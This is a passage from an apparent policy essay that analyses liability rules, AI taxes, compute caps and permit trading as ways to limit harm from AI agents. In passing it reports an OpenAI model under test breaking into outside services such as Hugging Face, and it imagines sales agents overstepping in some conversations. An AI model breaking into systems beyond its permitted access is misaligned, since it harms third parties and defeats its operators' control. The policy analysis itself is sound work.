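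Another gap is that some users keep running old versions. Guerra and colleagues expect heavy users to upgrade first, because a safer machine saves them the most effort on care. For everyone else, the manufacturer could offer free updates, set expiry dates or lease its machines instead of selling them. These measures don't help if the manufacturer has gone out of business, so they suggest treating the use of an obsolete machine as careless in itself, or having inspectors withdraw it. They also accept that strangers who are compensated for harm have little reason to limit their own exposure, but think this matters less than the behaviour of manufacturers and operators.

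### Making the operator check

The opposite approach makes the operator pay, in the hope that it will supervise the AI more closely. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyzes when this helps. A hallucination is a plausible but false output. In the paper's model, a professional asks an AI system for advice, decides whether to check it, and then chooses between a safe course and a risky one that may harm a client.

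Suppose a lawyer can settle a case, which harms nobody, or take it to trial, which earns the lawyer $4,000. There is a 30% chance that the case is a bad one, and then a trial costs the client $20,000 and does $4,000 of damage to the lawyer's reputation. Without advice, the lawyer should settle. The AI's advice is correct when the system is reliable and a coin toss when it isn't. For $200 the lawyer can check favourable advice, which exposes 80% of the worthless answers. (De Chiara and colleagues use these figures for an illustration, here read as thousands of dollars.)

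If the lawyer is liable, the lawyer checks the system's advice whenever the system is reliable between 14% and 89% of the time. Below that range the advice is not worth following, and above it the check is not worth $200. These are the right decisions for society. But the developer does nothing to improve the system, because lawyers can't see an improvement before they buy and so won't pay more for it.

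If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy to reduce the damages it pays. The lawyer then risks only reputation and stops checking the advice. Even a lawyer who knew the advice was worthless would go to trial, because a 30% chance of losing $4,000 is an expected loss of $1,200, which is less than the $4,000 the lawyer earns.

| Reliability at the start | Lawyer liable: does the lawyer check? | Net benefit per case | Developer liable: reliability after investment | Net benefit per case |
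|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | $504 | 48% | $235 |
| 50% | Yes | $1,120 | 63% | $987 |
| 80% | Yes | $2,044 | 89% | $2,189 |
| 90% | No | $2,360 | 98% | $2,601 |

Operator liability is the better rule only where it leads the lawyer to check, and by about 65% reliability, better technology brings a larger gain than checking does. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves. They also find that if everyone could observe a system's accuracy, operator liability would lead to the right choice on both decisions, because buyers would then pay for improvements. Published independent tests would therefore strengthen the case for making operators pay.

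A compromise is to make the operator liable unless it checked the system's work, in which case the developer pays. Operators then check more, sometimes too much, to shift liability to the developer. Once the system is accurate enough that nobody bothers to check, the developer owes nothing and stops investing. Guerra's rule avoids this if courts ask whether a check was worth making. At 90% reliability it isn't, so a lawyer who skipped it would count as careful and the developer would still pay. If courts only asked for proof of checking, operators might also click through a thousand approvals a day without reading them.

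The most useful result for agents is that operator liability is justified by the supervision it produces. The model can't show how many tasks an operator should run, because each user in it makes a single decision. It also assumes that companies can pay, and De Chiara and colleagues say that relaxing this assumption would change the best division of liability.

### What agency law offers

Kolt uses agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, as a guide to who should answer for an AI agent, without proposing to apply it directly to software. The person an agent acts for, called the principal, is liable for wrongs they authorised or later approved, and for their own carelessness in choosing, training, supervising or controlling the agent. For an AI agent, liability for carelessness could reach both the developer, which trains the agent, and the operator, which supervises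 it. An operator that switched off approvals for large payments might be a careless supervisor.

This is still a negligence rule, so a company that supervised its agents reasonably would owe nothing more for running ten times as many. Kolt does cite the legal scholar Paula Dalley's point that delegation lets a business expand, which puts the public at more risk. With human workers, the law addresses this by making employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. A company that replaced its staff with agents might escape that rule, because it is hard to say a program was careless. Kolt also cites Ayres and Balkin, who argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a person.

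Applying agency law to AI could let operators reduce their liability by giving their agents more freedom, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt would instead base liability on who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to compensate for it. That would probably make the developer liable for a flaw in the model and the operator liable for reckless permissions. Kolt also warns against holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones, because well-funded developers might then leave specialised work to companies that build less safe agents.

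Current law gives only part of an answer. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that under American hacking law a person, not the agent, gains access to a computer. Masnick (2026), in Techdirt, notes that the hard part is deciding which person. According to the podcast Margin of Thought, California has moved to stop companies from blaming the agent in their defense. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still finds important gaps, especially in the liability of model developers.

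### Joint liability for hosts and users

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, Tech Policy Press, July 2026) proposes making the company that hosts a model and the person or company that uses it jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or using it, so a victim could collect the whole sum from either. Liability would be strict, as it is for blasting. Porcaro wrote after an OpenAI model under test broke into several outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Under Porcaro's rule, a jury would not have to decide what precautions are reasonable for such a test.

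Victims would usually sue the host, since it is more likely to have money. The host could then charge its customers by use, so in practice the rule would work much like the one Guerra and colleagues propose. The main difference is that the host would also pay for harm caused by careless customers, unless it could recover the money from them.

However, the host may not be the developer. If a developer publishes a model's weights and a customer runs the model on rented servers, the cloud company would pay instead of the developer. Cloud companies would then have a reason to refuse risky models, but the developer would have no more reason than before to make its models safe. If the customer used its own computers, only the customer would pay.

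Porcaro admits that courts might not accept the idea, because they have traditionally reserved this kind of strict liability for activities that risk physical injury or property damage, and data theft is neither. State legislatures could adopt it without waiting for Congress, since tort law is mainly state law.

### Which operators would stop

The main objection to making operators pay is that the wrong ones would stop using agents. A hospital with a lot to lose may drop an agent that does more good than harm, while a company close to bankruptcy keeps its agents running. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* gives the example of a startup that builds a sales agent on a frontier model and sells it to a company in decline. When business dries up, the managers prompt the agents to be more aggressive, and in a small fraction of tens of thousands of sales conversations the agents go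 too far.

In the earlier example, the expected harm is $2 per task, and an operator that can pay the damages in full stops at 8,000 tasks. An operator that can pay only a quarter of the damages counts 50 cents of harm per task and runs 9,500. It also has less reason to check what the agents do.

The best reply is to collect the money in advance. A $2 fee per task costs a failing company as much as a healthy one, so both stop at 8,000. But the developer has to be able to tell careful customers from careless ones. If careful operators cause $1 of harm per task and careless ones $3, then under a uniform $2 fee careful operators give up tasks worth between $1 and $2, while careless ones keep tasks worth between $2 and $3. As careful operators leave, the average harm rises, and the fee has to rise with it. A developer that hosts the model can see some of the difference, such as which actions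 run without approval. It could also have seen the instruction to sell more aggressively, though customers may not want it to read their instructions.

Another option is to keep operators liable and make the developer cover whatever they cannot pay. De Chiara and colleagues trace this arrangement to an earlier model by Hay and Spier (2005). Operators with money would still have a reason to be careful, and the developer would have a reason to vet the others or require them to buy insurance, though it might also refuse to serve small companies. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, a16z argues that liability should target harmful use, not development, because founders who fear large fines will build less. The firm invests in startups, so it has a financial interest in the question. Making only users liable would leave developers with little reason to make their models more accurate when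 buyers can't judge accuracy themselves.

ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) discusses a no-fault compensation scheme, which would quickly pay people harmed by agents without deciding who was to blame. The scheme would protect people harmed by companies that cannot pay. It would limit the use of agents only if each company's contribution rose with the number of tasks it ran, in which case the contribution would work much like a tax.

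## Taxes on AI use

A compulsory contribution on every task a company runs is close to a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to outsiders. The economist Arthur Pigou made the case for such taxes in 1920. In the agent market, careful firms under a negligence rule charge $1 a task and sell 9 million tasks, although each task still does $2 of harm to strangers. A tax of $2 a task raises the price to $3 and cuts sales to 7 million tasks, the efficient number. The net benefit rises from $22.5 million to $24.5 million, the most that strict liability could achieve if every victim sued and won.

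A tax authority needs to know only the harm per task, because each buyer decides whether a task is worth the higher price. A court that tried to limit volume directly would need to know more about buyers. Nobody has to trace an accident to a particular model, and the government collects the money while the firm can still pay. The tax also covers harms too small to sue over.

Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that tax revenue helps the people an activity has harmed only if the law sets it aside for them. In the agent market, the tax would raise $14 million, which equals the harm from 7 million tasks, so a government could compensate every victim in full.

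The tax rate has to account for the damages firms already pay. If firms were strictly liable and also paid the $2 tax, they would pay for the harm twice. The price would rise to $5, customers would buy 5 million tasks, and the net benefit would fall back to $22.5 million, the same as under negligence with no tax.

### What a flat tax does for care

A tax of $2 on every task gives a firm no reason to make its tasks safer, because the firm pays the same however safe they are. Without liability, firms would spend nothing on care and each task would do $5 of harm. The best flat tax would then be $5, buyers would purchase 5 million tasks, and the net benefit would be $12.5 million, far less than a negligence rule achieves with no tax. A flat tax is therefore useful in addition to liability but a poor replacement for it.

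A tax could encourage care if each firm's rate depended on its own risk. In the agent market, a firm would pay $5 in tax per task if it took no precautions, $2 if it spent $1 on them and $1 if it spent $3. It would therefore spend $1, as it would under strict liability. But the tax authority would have to measure each firm's risk in advance, including the effect of precautions that courts cannot observe. Under strict liability, a court can wait for an accident and measure the damage.

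Faivre and Cen discuss a simpler version, in which developers pay less if their systems do well on safety benchmarks. They warn that firms may learn to do well on the benchmarks without reducing the underlying risk much.

An authority that charges everyone a single rate doesn't have to set it exactly right. In the agent market the waste, in millions of dollars, is half the square of the gap between the tax and the true harm of $2. A tax of $1 or $3 wastes $500,000, and a tax of $4 wastes $2 million, the same as no tax. Any tax below twice the true harm is better than none. That margin is reassuring for everyday errors, which companies can count, but estimates of rare disasters can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and a tax ten times too high would close this market. A government that is more certain of the right volume than of the harm could fix the volume and let firms trade permits for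 it.

### Taxes meant to raise money

Most of the AI taxes proposed in 2026 are meant to make up for the revenue the government would lose if AI replaced many workers. About three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour. A tax with this purpose should change what people do as little as possible, whereas a Pigouvian tax works only by changing what they do.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on things as different as data centres' water and layoffs. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) sets out which kinds of AI tax suit each stage of the technology, and *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues for taxing tokens. Representative Greg Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House on 6 August. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal token tax in May, according to Digital Today.

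| Proposal | What it taxes | Rate | What triggers or changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Lockwood | AI services sold to consumers, with business use exempt | None given | A tax on AI systems' own accumulation of resources would follow only if they came to run as independent firms |
| Irwin and colleagues | Tokens sold to final users by large AI companies | A percentage of the bill, 10% in their example | Applies above a revenue threshold, and could wait until AI transforms the economy |
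| Casar's bill | The larger of two amounts, based on token value and on AI revenue | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue | The rates rise once unemployment passes 5% |
| Cuban | Tokens from commercial providers, with open-source models and personal devices exempt | Under 50 cents per million tokens | None |

Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business use because a tax on something firms use in production adds to costs at every later stage. They would tax a consumer chatbot but not an AI system in a factory, and they compare a tax on computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on an Anthropic advisory council.) The exemption makes sense for raising money but not for reducing harm, because an agent that damages a stranger's files does as much damage when it works for a company as when it works for a household, and a company may run thousands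 of tasks a week.

Irwin and colleagues also tax only final use, and devote much of their paper to enforcement. Developers could under-report their tokens, so the cloud company that runs the model would check the count in up to three stages:

1. It compares the developer's figures with its own logs, without seeing inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges a norm, based on the average number of tokens that this type of model uses in a run. The idea comes from the way Norway taxes oil.
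3. If the norm fails too, outside auditors examine how the model generated its output.

Only the third stage would work today, as the researchers acknowledge, because nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two. A developer can split the same text into tokens in several ways, generate hidden tokens while the model reasons, or secretly run a cheaper model than the one it reports. A developer with its own data centres would also be checking itself. But much of this effort may be unnecessary. A tax on a percentage of the bill requires an honest record of sales, which tax authorities already know how to audit. The exact number of tokens matters mainly if the tax is a fixed charge per token.

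Casar's bill would spend the revenue on creating jobs. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, the tax rates depend on U-4, a measure of unemployment that includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, a company that deploys an openly published model pays the tax itself, but only if it uses the model to cut its workforce costs. In The American Prospect, Casar writes that the tax should slow job losses as well as pay for new jobs, so it is partly meant to change behaviour. But because the rate depends on unemployment, it doesn't track harms unrelated to jobs, such as an AI agent emptying a stranger's bank account.

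Today On Chain's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax* reports that Cuban expects the tax to raise $10 billion a year to reduce the federal debt. At 50 cents per million tokens, raising that much would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year. At the rate given earlier, software built on OpenAI's models alone uses about 8 quadrillion a year, so the estimate is at least plausible, though not all of that use is American.

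Other proposals also aim mainly to raise revenue. Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) describes a Senate plan to tax AI companies' revenue and spend the money on retraining. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax that would give Americans shares in the leading AI companies.

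At these rates, the taxes would barely reduce AI use. If a task in the agent market used 200,000 tokens, Cuban's tax would add at most 10 cents to its price, and firms would sell 8.9 million tasks instead of 9 million. A task would have to use 4 million tokens for the tax to reach $2.

### Which harms a tax can match

Faivre and Cen ask of each harm of AI whether a tax could track it. A tax meant to correct a harm needs a base that officials can measure, that rises and falls with the harm, and that the company can reduce. Electricity and water use at data centres are the best bases, because utilities already meter them. A tax on the sale of tokens would miss the electricity used in training models. A tax on renting computing power would cover training but miss companies that own their data centres, unless it also applied to their internal use. A tax on electricity and water use would cover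 both training and company-owned data centres. Virginia's legislature has already approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A uniform rate would still be imprecise, because using a gallon of water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one.

Faivre and Cen also think a tax could replace lost payroll taxes. AI systems earn no wages to tax, so they consider taxing AI use or unusually high profits instead. They suggest the tax on unusually high profits for the dangers of very large models, including biological and other catastrophic risks. It would raise money from the companies that gain most, but it would not be tied to any particular danger, so a company would have no more reason than before to test a model properly or limit its use.

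They think some harms should not be taxed at all, because taxing discrimination or the loss of privacy would suggest that a company may violate people's rights as long as it pays.

Accidents caused by agents fall in between. Companies could count tasks, much as utilities count kilowatt-hours, but one task may do thousands of times as much harm as another.

### Tokens as a measure of risk

The number of tokens an AI uses is an even worse measure of harm than the number of tasks it does. Sending a payment to the wrong account takes very few tokens, while summarising a long novel takes many and harms nobody. According to The AI Daily Brief, one of David Friedman's objections to Cuban's proposal is that a million tokens might be spam or valuable legal analysis. The count also depends on the developer's software and on the language. The same content takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin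 as in English, and 10 to 15 times as many in some less common languages. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different languages and types of model, which deals with the differences in count but not with what the tokens are used for.

A token tax can make careful use of AI more expensive. Having one model review another's actions before they take effect uses tokens, and so does having a model reason at length before it acts. A company trying to reduce its tax bill might cut both.

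Developers may soon change how they charge. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wants business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. That would make a token tax harder to collect, but a tax on tasks would be easier to collect because developers would have a record of each job.

### Falling prices

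In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it would fall 169-fold in two years. The table shows what this would do to two taxes that start out equal, if all of the fall came from cheaper tokens. One tax is a fixed 50 cents per million tokens and the other is 74% of the price. The starting price is the 68 cents per million tokens that American businesses were paying in September, according to Roytburg.

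| | Price per million tokens, before tax | With the fixed charge | With the percentage tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 68 cents | 118 cents | 118 cents |
| After one year | 5.2 cents | 55.2 cents | 9.1 cents |
| After two years | 0.4 cents | 50.4 cents | 0.7 cents |

After two years the fixed charge is 124 times the price of the tokens. This would be a serious flaw in a tax meant to raise money, because it would stop a huge number of worthwhile uses, but it is not necessarily a flaw in a tax meant to reduce harm. If a million tokens still do 50 cents of harm, the right tax is still 50 cents, however cheap computing has become.

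The percentage tax has the opposite problem, because it shrinks as computing gets cheaper. Suppose the computing for each task in the agent market costs $4, and a 50% tax adds $2, which matches the harm. Two years later the computing costs 2.4 cents and the tax is about 1 cent, but each task still does $2 of harm. Cheaper computing makes more tasks worth running, so the right number of tasks rises from 7 million to about 11 million, but firms would sell about 13 million.

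Irwin and colleagues overlook this when they compare their token tax with a tax on computing operations. They argue that halving the computing needed to write 1,000 tokens would halve a tax on operations but leave the token tax unchanged. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but they propose a percentage of the bill, so their tax would fall whenever developers passed their savings on to customers.

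The tax on each task can also shrink under a fixed charge per token, because a model can become cheaper by needing fewer tokens for the same work. If that explained the whole 169-fold fall, the tax on each task would drop from $2 to about 1 cent, as it did under the percentage tax. Only a charge per task would stay at $2.

Prices may not fall this fast. Roytburg reports that the average price businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September, partly because companies switched to simpler models. At that pace, the price would be about 8 cents two years later, and a 50-cent charge would be six times that. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of solving problems fell 3-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another. Legislators who wrote any of these rates into law would have to revise them often or give an agency the power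 to do so.

### Moving out of the tax's reach

Some AI use will move to wherever the tax doesn't apply. Faivre and Cen expect taxes on data centres to push computing into other states or countries. The strain on local water and power would move with it, but the harm from agents would not, since an agent running on a foreign server can still damage files at home. A tax on sales is harder to escape because it depends on where the customer is. Irwin and colleagues like that this would also bring in revenue for countries that use AI but have no AI companies of their own. They note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed American digital services, and suggest groups of countries, such as the European Union, act together.

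People who run models themselves are harder to tax. Cuban would exempt them, and Irwin and colleagues treat taxing them as an unsolved problem that might require governments to keep a register of advanced chips.

The exemption could do a lot of damage. Suppose some buyers in the agent market can run an openly published model themselves for an extra $2 a task. When they do, they take no care because victims cannot trace them, so each task does $5 of harm. With no tax, they buy the careful firms' service for $1, but they switch to their own models once the tax raises that price to $3. If everyone switched, they would run 8 million tasks, and the harm and costs would exceed the benefits by $8 million. Society would be worse off than with no tax if more than about 6% of buyers switched.

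In September only 3.6% of businesses on the payment platform that collected Roytburg's price data used open-source or Chinese models. Running a model well takes skill and equipment, so few others would probably switch to avoid a tax of a few per cent. A tax that tripled the price, as in the example, would give many more a reason to try.

### Objections to taxing AI

Many critics object to compute taxes, which fall on the processing power that trains or runs models. Michel argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that they raise costs before anyone has produced a final good or service. Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* compares them to taxing ladders to protect people who climb trees with their bare hands. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* rejects the comparison with cigarette taxes, because AI also contributes to medical advances, translation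 and engineering.

These arguments are good against taxing all computing at one rate but weaker against a tax that matches the harm, which stops only tasks whose costs, including that harm, exceed their benefits. The critics are right that benefits to outsiders should count too. Where those benefits equal the remaining harm, the right tax is zero.

A tax on AI can differ greatly from a tax on harm. Ramzanali's list includes a tax on robotaxis, but at the crash rates given earlier, a tax based on injuries would charge human drivers over five times as much per mile as Waymo. Taxing only robotaxis would push some passengers back towards human-driven cars, which are more dangerous.

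Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the two purposes of an AI tax conflict, because a tax that greatly reduces AI use leaves little to tax, and one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. How soon the conflict appears depends on how buyers respond. In the agent market, raising the tax both increases revenue and reduces use until the rate reaches $4.50. The $2 tax cuts volume by 22% and still raises $14 million. But a government that came to depend on the money would have a reason to keep the rate at $4.50, where revenue is highest, even though that is more than twice the harm.

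Gordon and Patel would prefer heavier taxes on capital income in general. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, would rely on broad consumption taxes and says the corporate income tax already covers AI profits. Ramzanali replies that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Even when firms do pay it, a tax on profits does little to reduce harm to strangers. It gives a firm no reason to sell less, because the sales volume that earns the most before the tax also earns the most after it.

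Some supporters want a tax to slow the spread of AI, but rapidly falling costs make that difficult. If the price of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, a tax that permanently doubles the price makes any use affordable a little over three months later. The delay is two weeks for a 10% tax and about four days for a 3% tax, like the one on revenue in Casar's bill.

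## Caps on compute

Unlike a tax, which fixes the price of an extra task and lets buyers decide how many to run, a cap fixes the number of tasks and lets the price adjust. In the agent market, a cap of 7 million tasks gives the same volume as the $2 tax. Buyers bid for the limited supply until the price reaches $3. The firms keep the $14 million that the tax would have raised, unless the government sells the right to run tasks.

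### Prices and quantities

The economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes and caps in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Their results differ when the government has to set them before it knows what buyers want. Suppose each task costs society $3, and the government expects the last of $z$ million tasks to be worth $10 - z$ dollars. It can aim for 7 million tasks with either a cap or a $2 tax that raises the price to $3. If the last task turns out to be worth $12 - z$ dollars, the right volume is 9 million. The tax still produces that volume, because buyers keep buying until the last task is worth $3 to them. The cap blocks 2 million tasks worth between $3 and $5 each, for a net loss of $2 million.

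Now suppose harm jumps to $10 a task beyond 8 million, perhaps because the people who repair the damage can't keep up. With $1 of care, each task past that point costs society $11, so the right volume is 8 million. Under the tax, buyers still run 9 million. The last million tasks are worth $3.50 each on average but cost $11, a total loss of $7.5 million. A cap of 8 million loses nothing, and even the old cap of 7 million, set for the wrong demand, would lose only $1.5 million.

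Weitzman's general result compares two slopes. Let $b$ be how fast the value of another task falls as volume grows, and $d$ how fast the harm from another task rises. If the government's errors about demand have variance $\sigma^2$, the tax beats the cap on average by

$$\frac{\sigma^2 (b - d)}{2b^2}$$

In the first case $b$ is 1, $d$ is 0 and the error is 2, which gives the $2 million. The tax does better than the cap when harm rises more slowly than value falls, and worse when harm rises faster.

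Harm that builds up gradually may not be enough to favour a cap. Suppose agents get in one another's way, so that harm per task grows in proportion to volume and averages $2 at 7 million tasks. Each further million tasks then raises the harm from one more task by about 57 cents and lowers its value to buyers by $1. The tax is still better, though its advantage for the same error in estimating demand drops from $2 million to less than $0.9 million. For a cap to be better, harm has to rise more steeply. This could happen if a shared flaw overwhelms repair crews once enough copies fail together, or if models can do a new kind of damage once they reach a certain level of ability.

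Misjudging only the harm does not favour either the tax or the cap. If each task did $4 of harm instead of $2, both would lead to 7 million tasks when the right number was 5 million, because buyers don't react to harm that falls on strangers. The cap does better when demand and harm rise together, which seems likely for AI, since a model that turns out unusually capable is both more useful and more dangerous. If demand is $12 - z$ and harm is $4, the right volume is 7 million tasks, which is what the cap allows. The tax leads to 9 million and wastes $2 million.

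Nobody knows at what volume harm jumps. If it jumps at 8 million tasks and demand is high, a cap of 6 million loses $4 million and a cap of 9 million loses $7.5 million, so it is safer to set the cap too low than too high. A government could also combine a tax with a cap. A $2 tax with a cap of 8 million gives the right volume when demand is as expected, and also when demand is high and harm jumps. If demand is high and there is no jump, the combination loses only $500,000.

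### Why regulators would count chips

A cap on agent tasks would need a count of them, which developers often lack. Chips are easier to count. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that governments can enforce limits on computing because only a handful of companies make specialised AI hardware. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would combine legal limits with security features in the chips, like those in modern phones. Large data centres are also hard to hide. *Beyond a moratorium* (Resilience, 2026) reports that some can already draw 2 gigawatts, enough for 1.6 million homes.

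Compute is only a proxy for activity, and how good a proxy it is depends on which computing the law limits. A government could limit the operations used to train one model, the rate at which a model runs, the share of a company's computing that goes to each purpose, or the total number of data centres.

| Limit on | Volume | Autonomy | Release speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used to train one model | Hardly any effect | None | Holds back models that need larger training runs |
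| Rate at which a model runs | Falls, if the limit counts all copies | Limits how fast agents work, not what they may do | Little effect |
| Share of compute for building stronger models | May rise | None | Slows the next model |
| Total data centres | Grows more slowly | None | Slows, if training loses out to customers |

These limits do little about autonomy, because an agent that sends $5,000 without asking uses hardly any more compute than one that asks first.

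### Aguirre's limits on training and running

Aguirre proposes hard caps of $10^{27}$ operations for training a model and $10^{20}$ operations a second for running one. The caps are meant to stop companies building systems that are highly autonomous, broadly capable and more intelligent than people, and to keep AI from operating too quickly. A model running at the second cap would perform $10^{27}$ operations in about four months. Reaching that rate would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at their peak speed.

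The effect of the running cap on volume depends on whether it applies to each copy of a model or to all copies together. By the figure given earlier, OpenAI's models process over 15 billion tokens a minute for other companies' software. If one model did all of that and each token took a trillion operations, it would need $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations a second, two and a half times the limit. A cap on all copies together would therefore restrict how much a popular service could sell, while a cap on each copy would rule out only a single very fast system. Counting all the copies seems the better reading for someone worried about speed, since a thousand copies working on one problem can also move too quickly for people to follow.

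A regulator could slow running models in an emergency only if developers had built the means to do so. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026 that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Throttling limits the rate at which a system runs, but the bill would require developers to have that ability, not to stay below any particular rate.

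### California's limit on building stronger models

On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations that included a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own more capable successor (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors.

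California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act would limit the compute that large developers use to build more capable systems. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check these reports. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the cap as a limit on the share of computing that goes to self-improvement. The cap would apply to the five labs moving fastest, which Senator Becker did not name, and the state's emergency services office would adjust it every quarter.

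The office could also set its own limits on frontier research and delay a company's internal use of new models, but only after making regulatory findings and considering less burdensome options. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes the concern behind these powers as progress fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. That is a judgment about where harm starts to rise steeply, and Weitzman's analysis favours a quantity limit in that situation.

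Three weeks before the bill, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a similar policy with a numerical limit. From January 2027, a company could use at most 15% of its compute for capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more able. Larsen and Dean, who work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway in which AI speeds up its own improvement, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent disaster and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

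The worked example uses a somewhat looser limit of 20%. The table shows the share of a company's compute that goes to each use. Customer conversations that feed back into training count as capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
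| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The cap slows the next model and frees computing power for the current one. In this example, the company could serve about 2.7 times as many requests on the same chips, and it would probably cut its prices to use the extra capacity. If each use stayed equally risky, total harm would also rise 2.7-fold. To cancel that increase, the risk per use would have to fall by about 63%, nearly as large a reduction as OpenAI's GPT-5 update made in bad responses. Checks for misuse grow in proportion to the number of customers in the example, which helps. A company that replaces its models less often also has longer to find their faults. Larsen and Dean worry mainly about losing control of much stronger systems, and for that purpose the trade looks worthwhile. For everyday accidents involving strangers, a government would also need a tax or strict liability.

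A cap on the share of computing used for capabilities research also allows more research as a company's total computing grows. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% initially reduces research computing by a factor of 4.4. If the company doubled its total computing every year, it would return to its original amount of research computing in just over two years while staying within the cap.

### Checking where the compute goes

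Counting a company's chips is simpler than finding out what they are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the longer version of their proposal, set out the steps:

1. The company logs each job, with its owner, the type of chip and the hours used.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, using AI and human reviewers.
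3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects drawn at random from those it says do not improve capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

Sorting the jobs is the hardest part. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but admit they have no precise definition. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Companies could also avoid the count by running research on rented computers. The basic method would fail against a company that was trying to cheat, though Dean and Larsen think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all a company's compute, a lab that reported using the 15% limit could be using 21%, or 40% more than allowed.

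California could face the same disputes every month. But the bill has one advantage over a court judging negligence, because the state would need to value only the total benefits of the research projects, not the benefits of each one.

### Limits on data centres

A government can avoid sorting jobs altogether by limiting how much computing anyone can build. New York announced a one-year moratorium on new data centres in July 2026, and Long and Webb (2026) report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that the industry feared other states would follow. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop construction across the country until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers.

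The Limits to AI Act is meant to go beyond a moratorium. The Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, which opposes growth as an economic goal, presented it in November. The center supports the act partly because it fears that AI will escape human control and partly because data centres use energy and water and cause pollution. According to the article on Resilience, the largest data centre in 2010 could draw 0.1 gigawatts. Nvidia has announced plans for one 100 times larger.

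Limiting data centres makes sense if the harm is to the local grid or water supply, because those harms grow with the size of the buildings. The limits are less closely tied to AI accidents, because a company with a fixed supply of power can install newer chips that do more with each watt and choose which uses to give up. If it earns most from its strongest model, it may drop its lowest-paying customers and keep training. A state moratorium also moves construction elsewhere, as a state tax on data centres would.

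### Trading permits

Under cap-and-trade, a government issues a fixed number of permits and lets companies buy and sell them. With 7 million permits in the agent market, a permit would cost $2, the difference between what the last buyer would pay and the firm's $1 cost. Trading moves tasks to the buyers who value them most. Suppose one firm's customers would pay $5 more than its cost for another task, and a second firm's customers would pay only $1 more. If the second firm sells a permit to the first, the trade creates $4 of value without increasing the total number of tasks.

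The government can also learn from the permit price. If demand rises to $12 - z$, the price rises to $4, and a regulator that believes each task does $2 of harm can see that the cap is too tight. It could promise in advance to sell extra permits at $2, and buyers would run 9 million tasks, the right number. But the cap would then work like a tax and would no longer protect against a sudden jump in harm.

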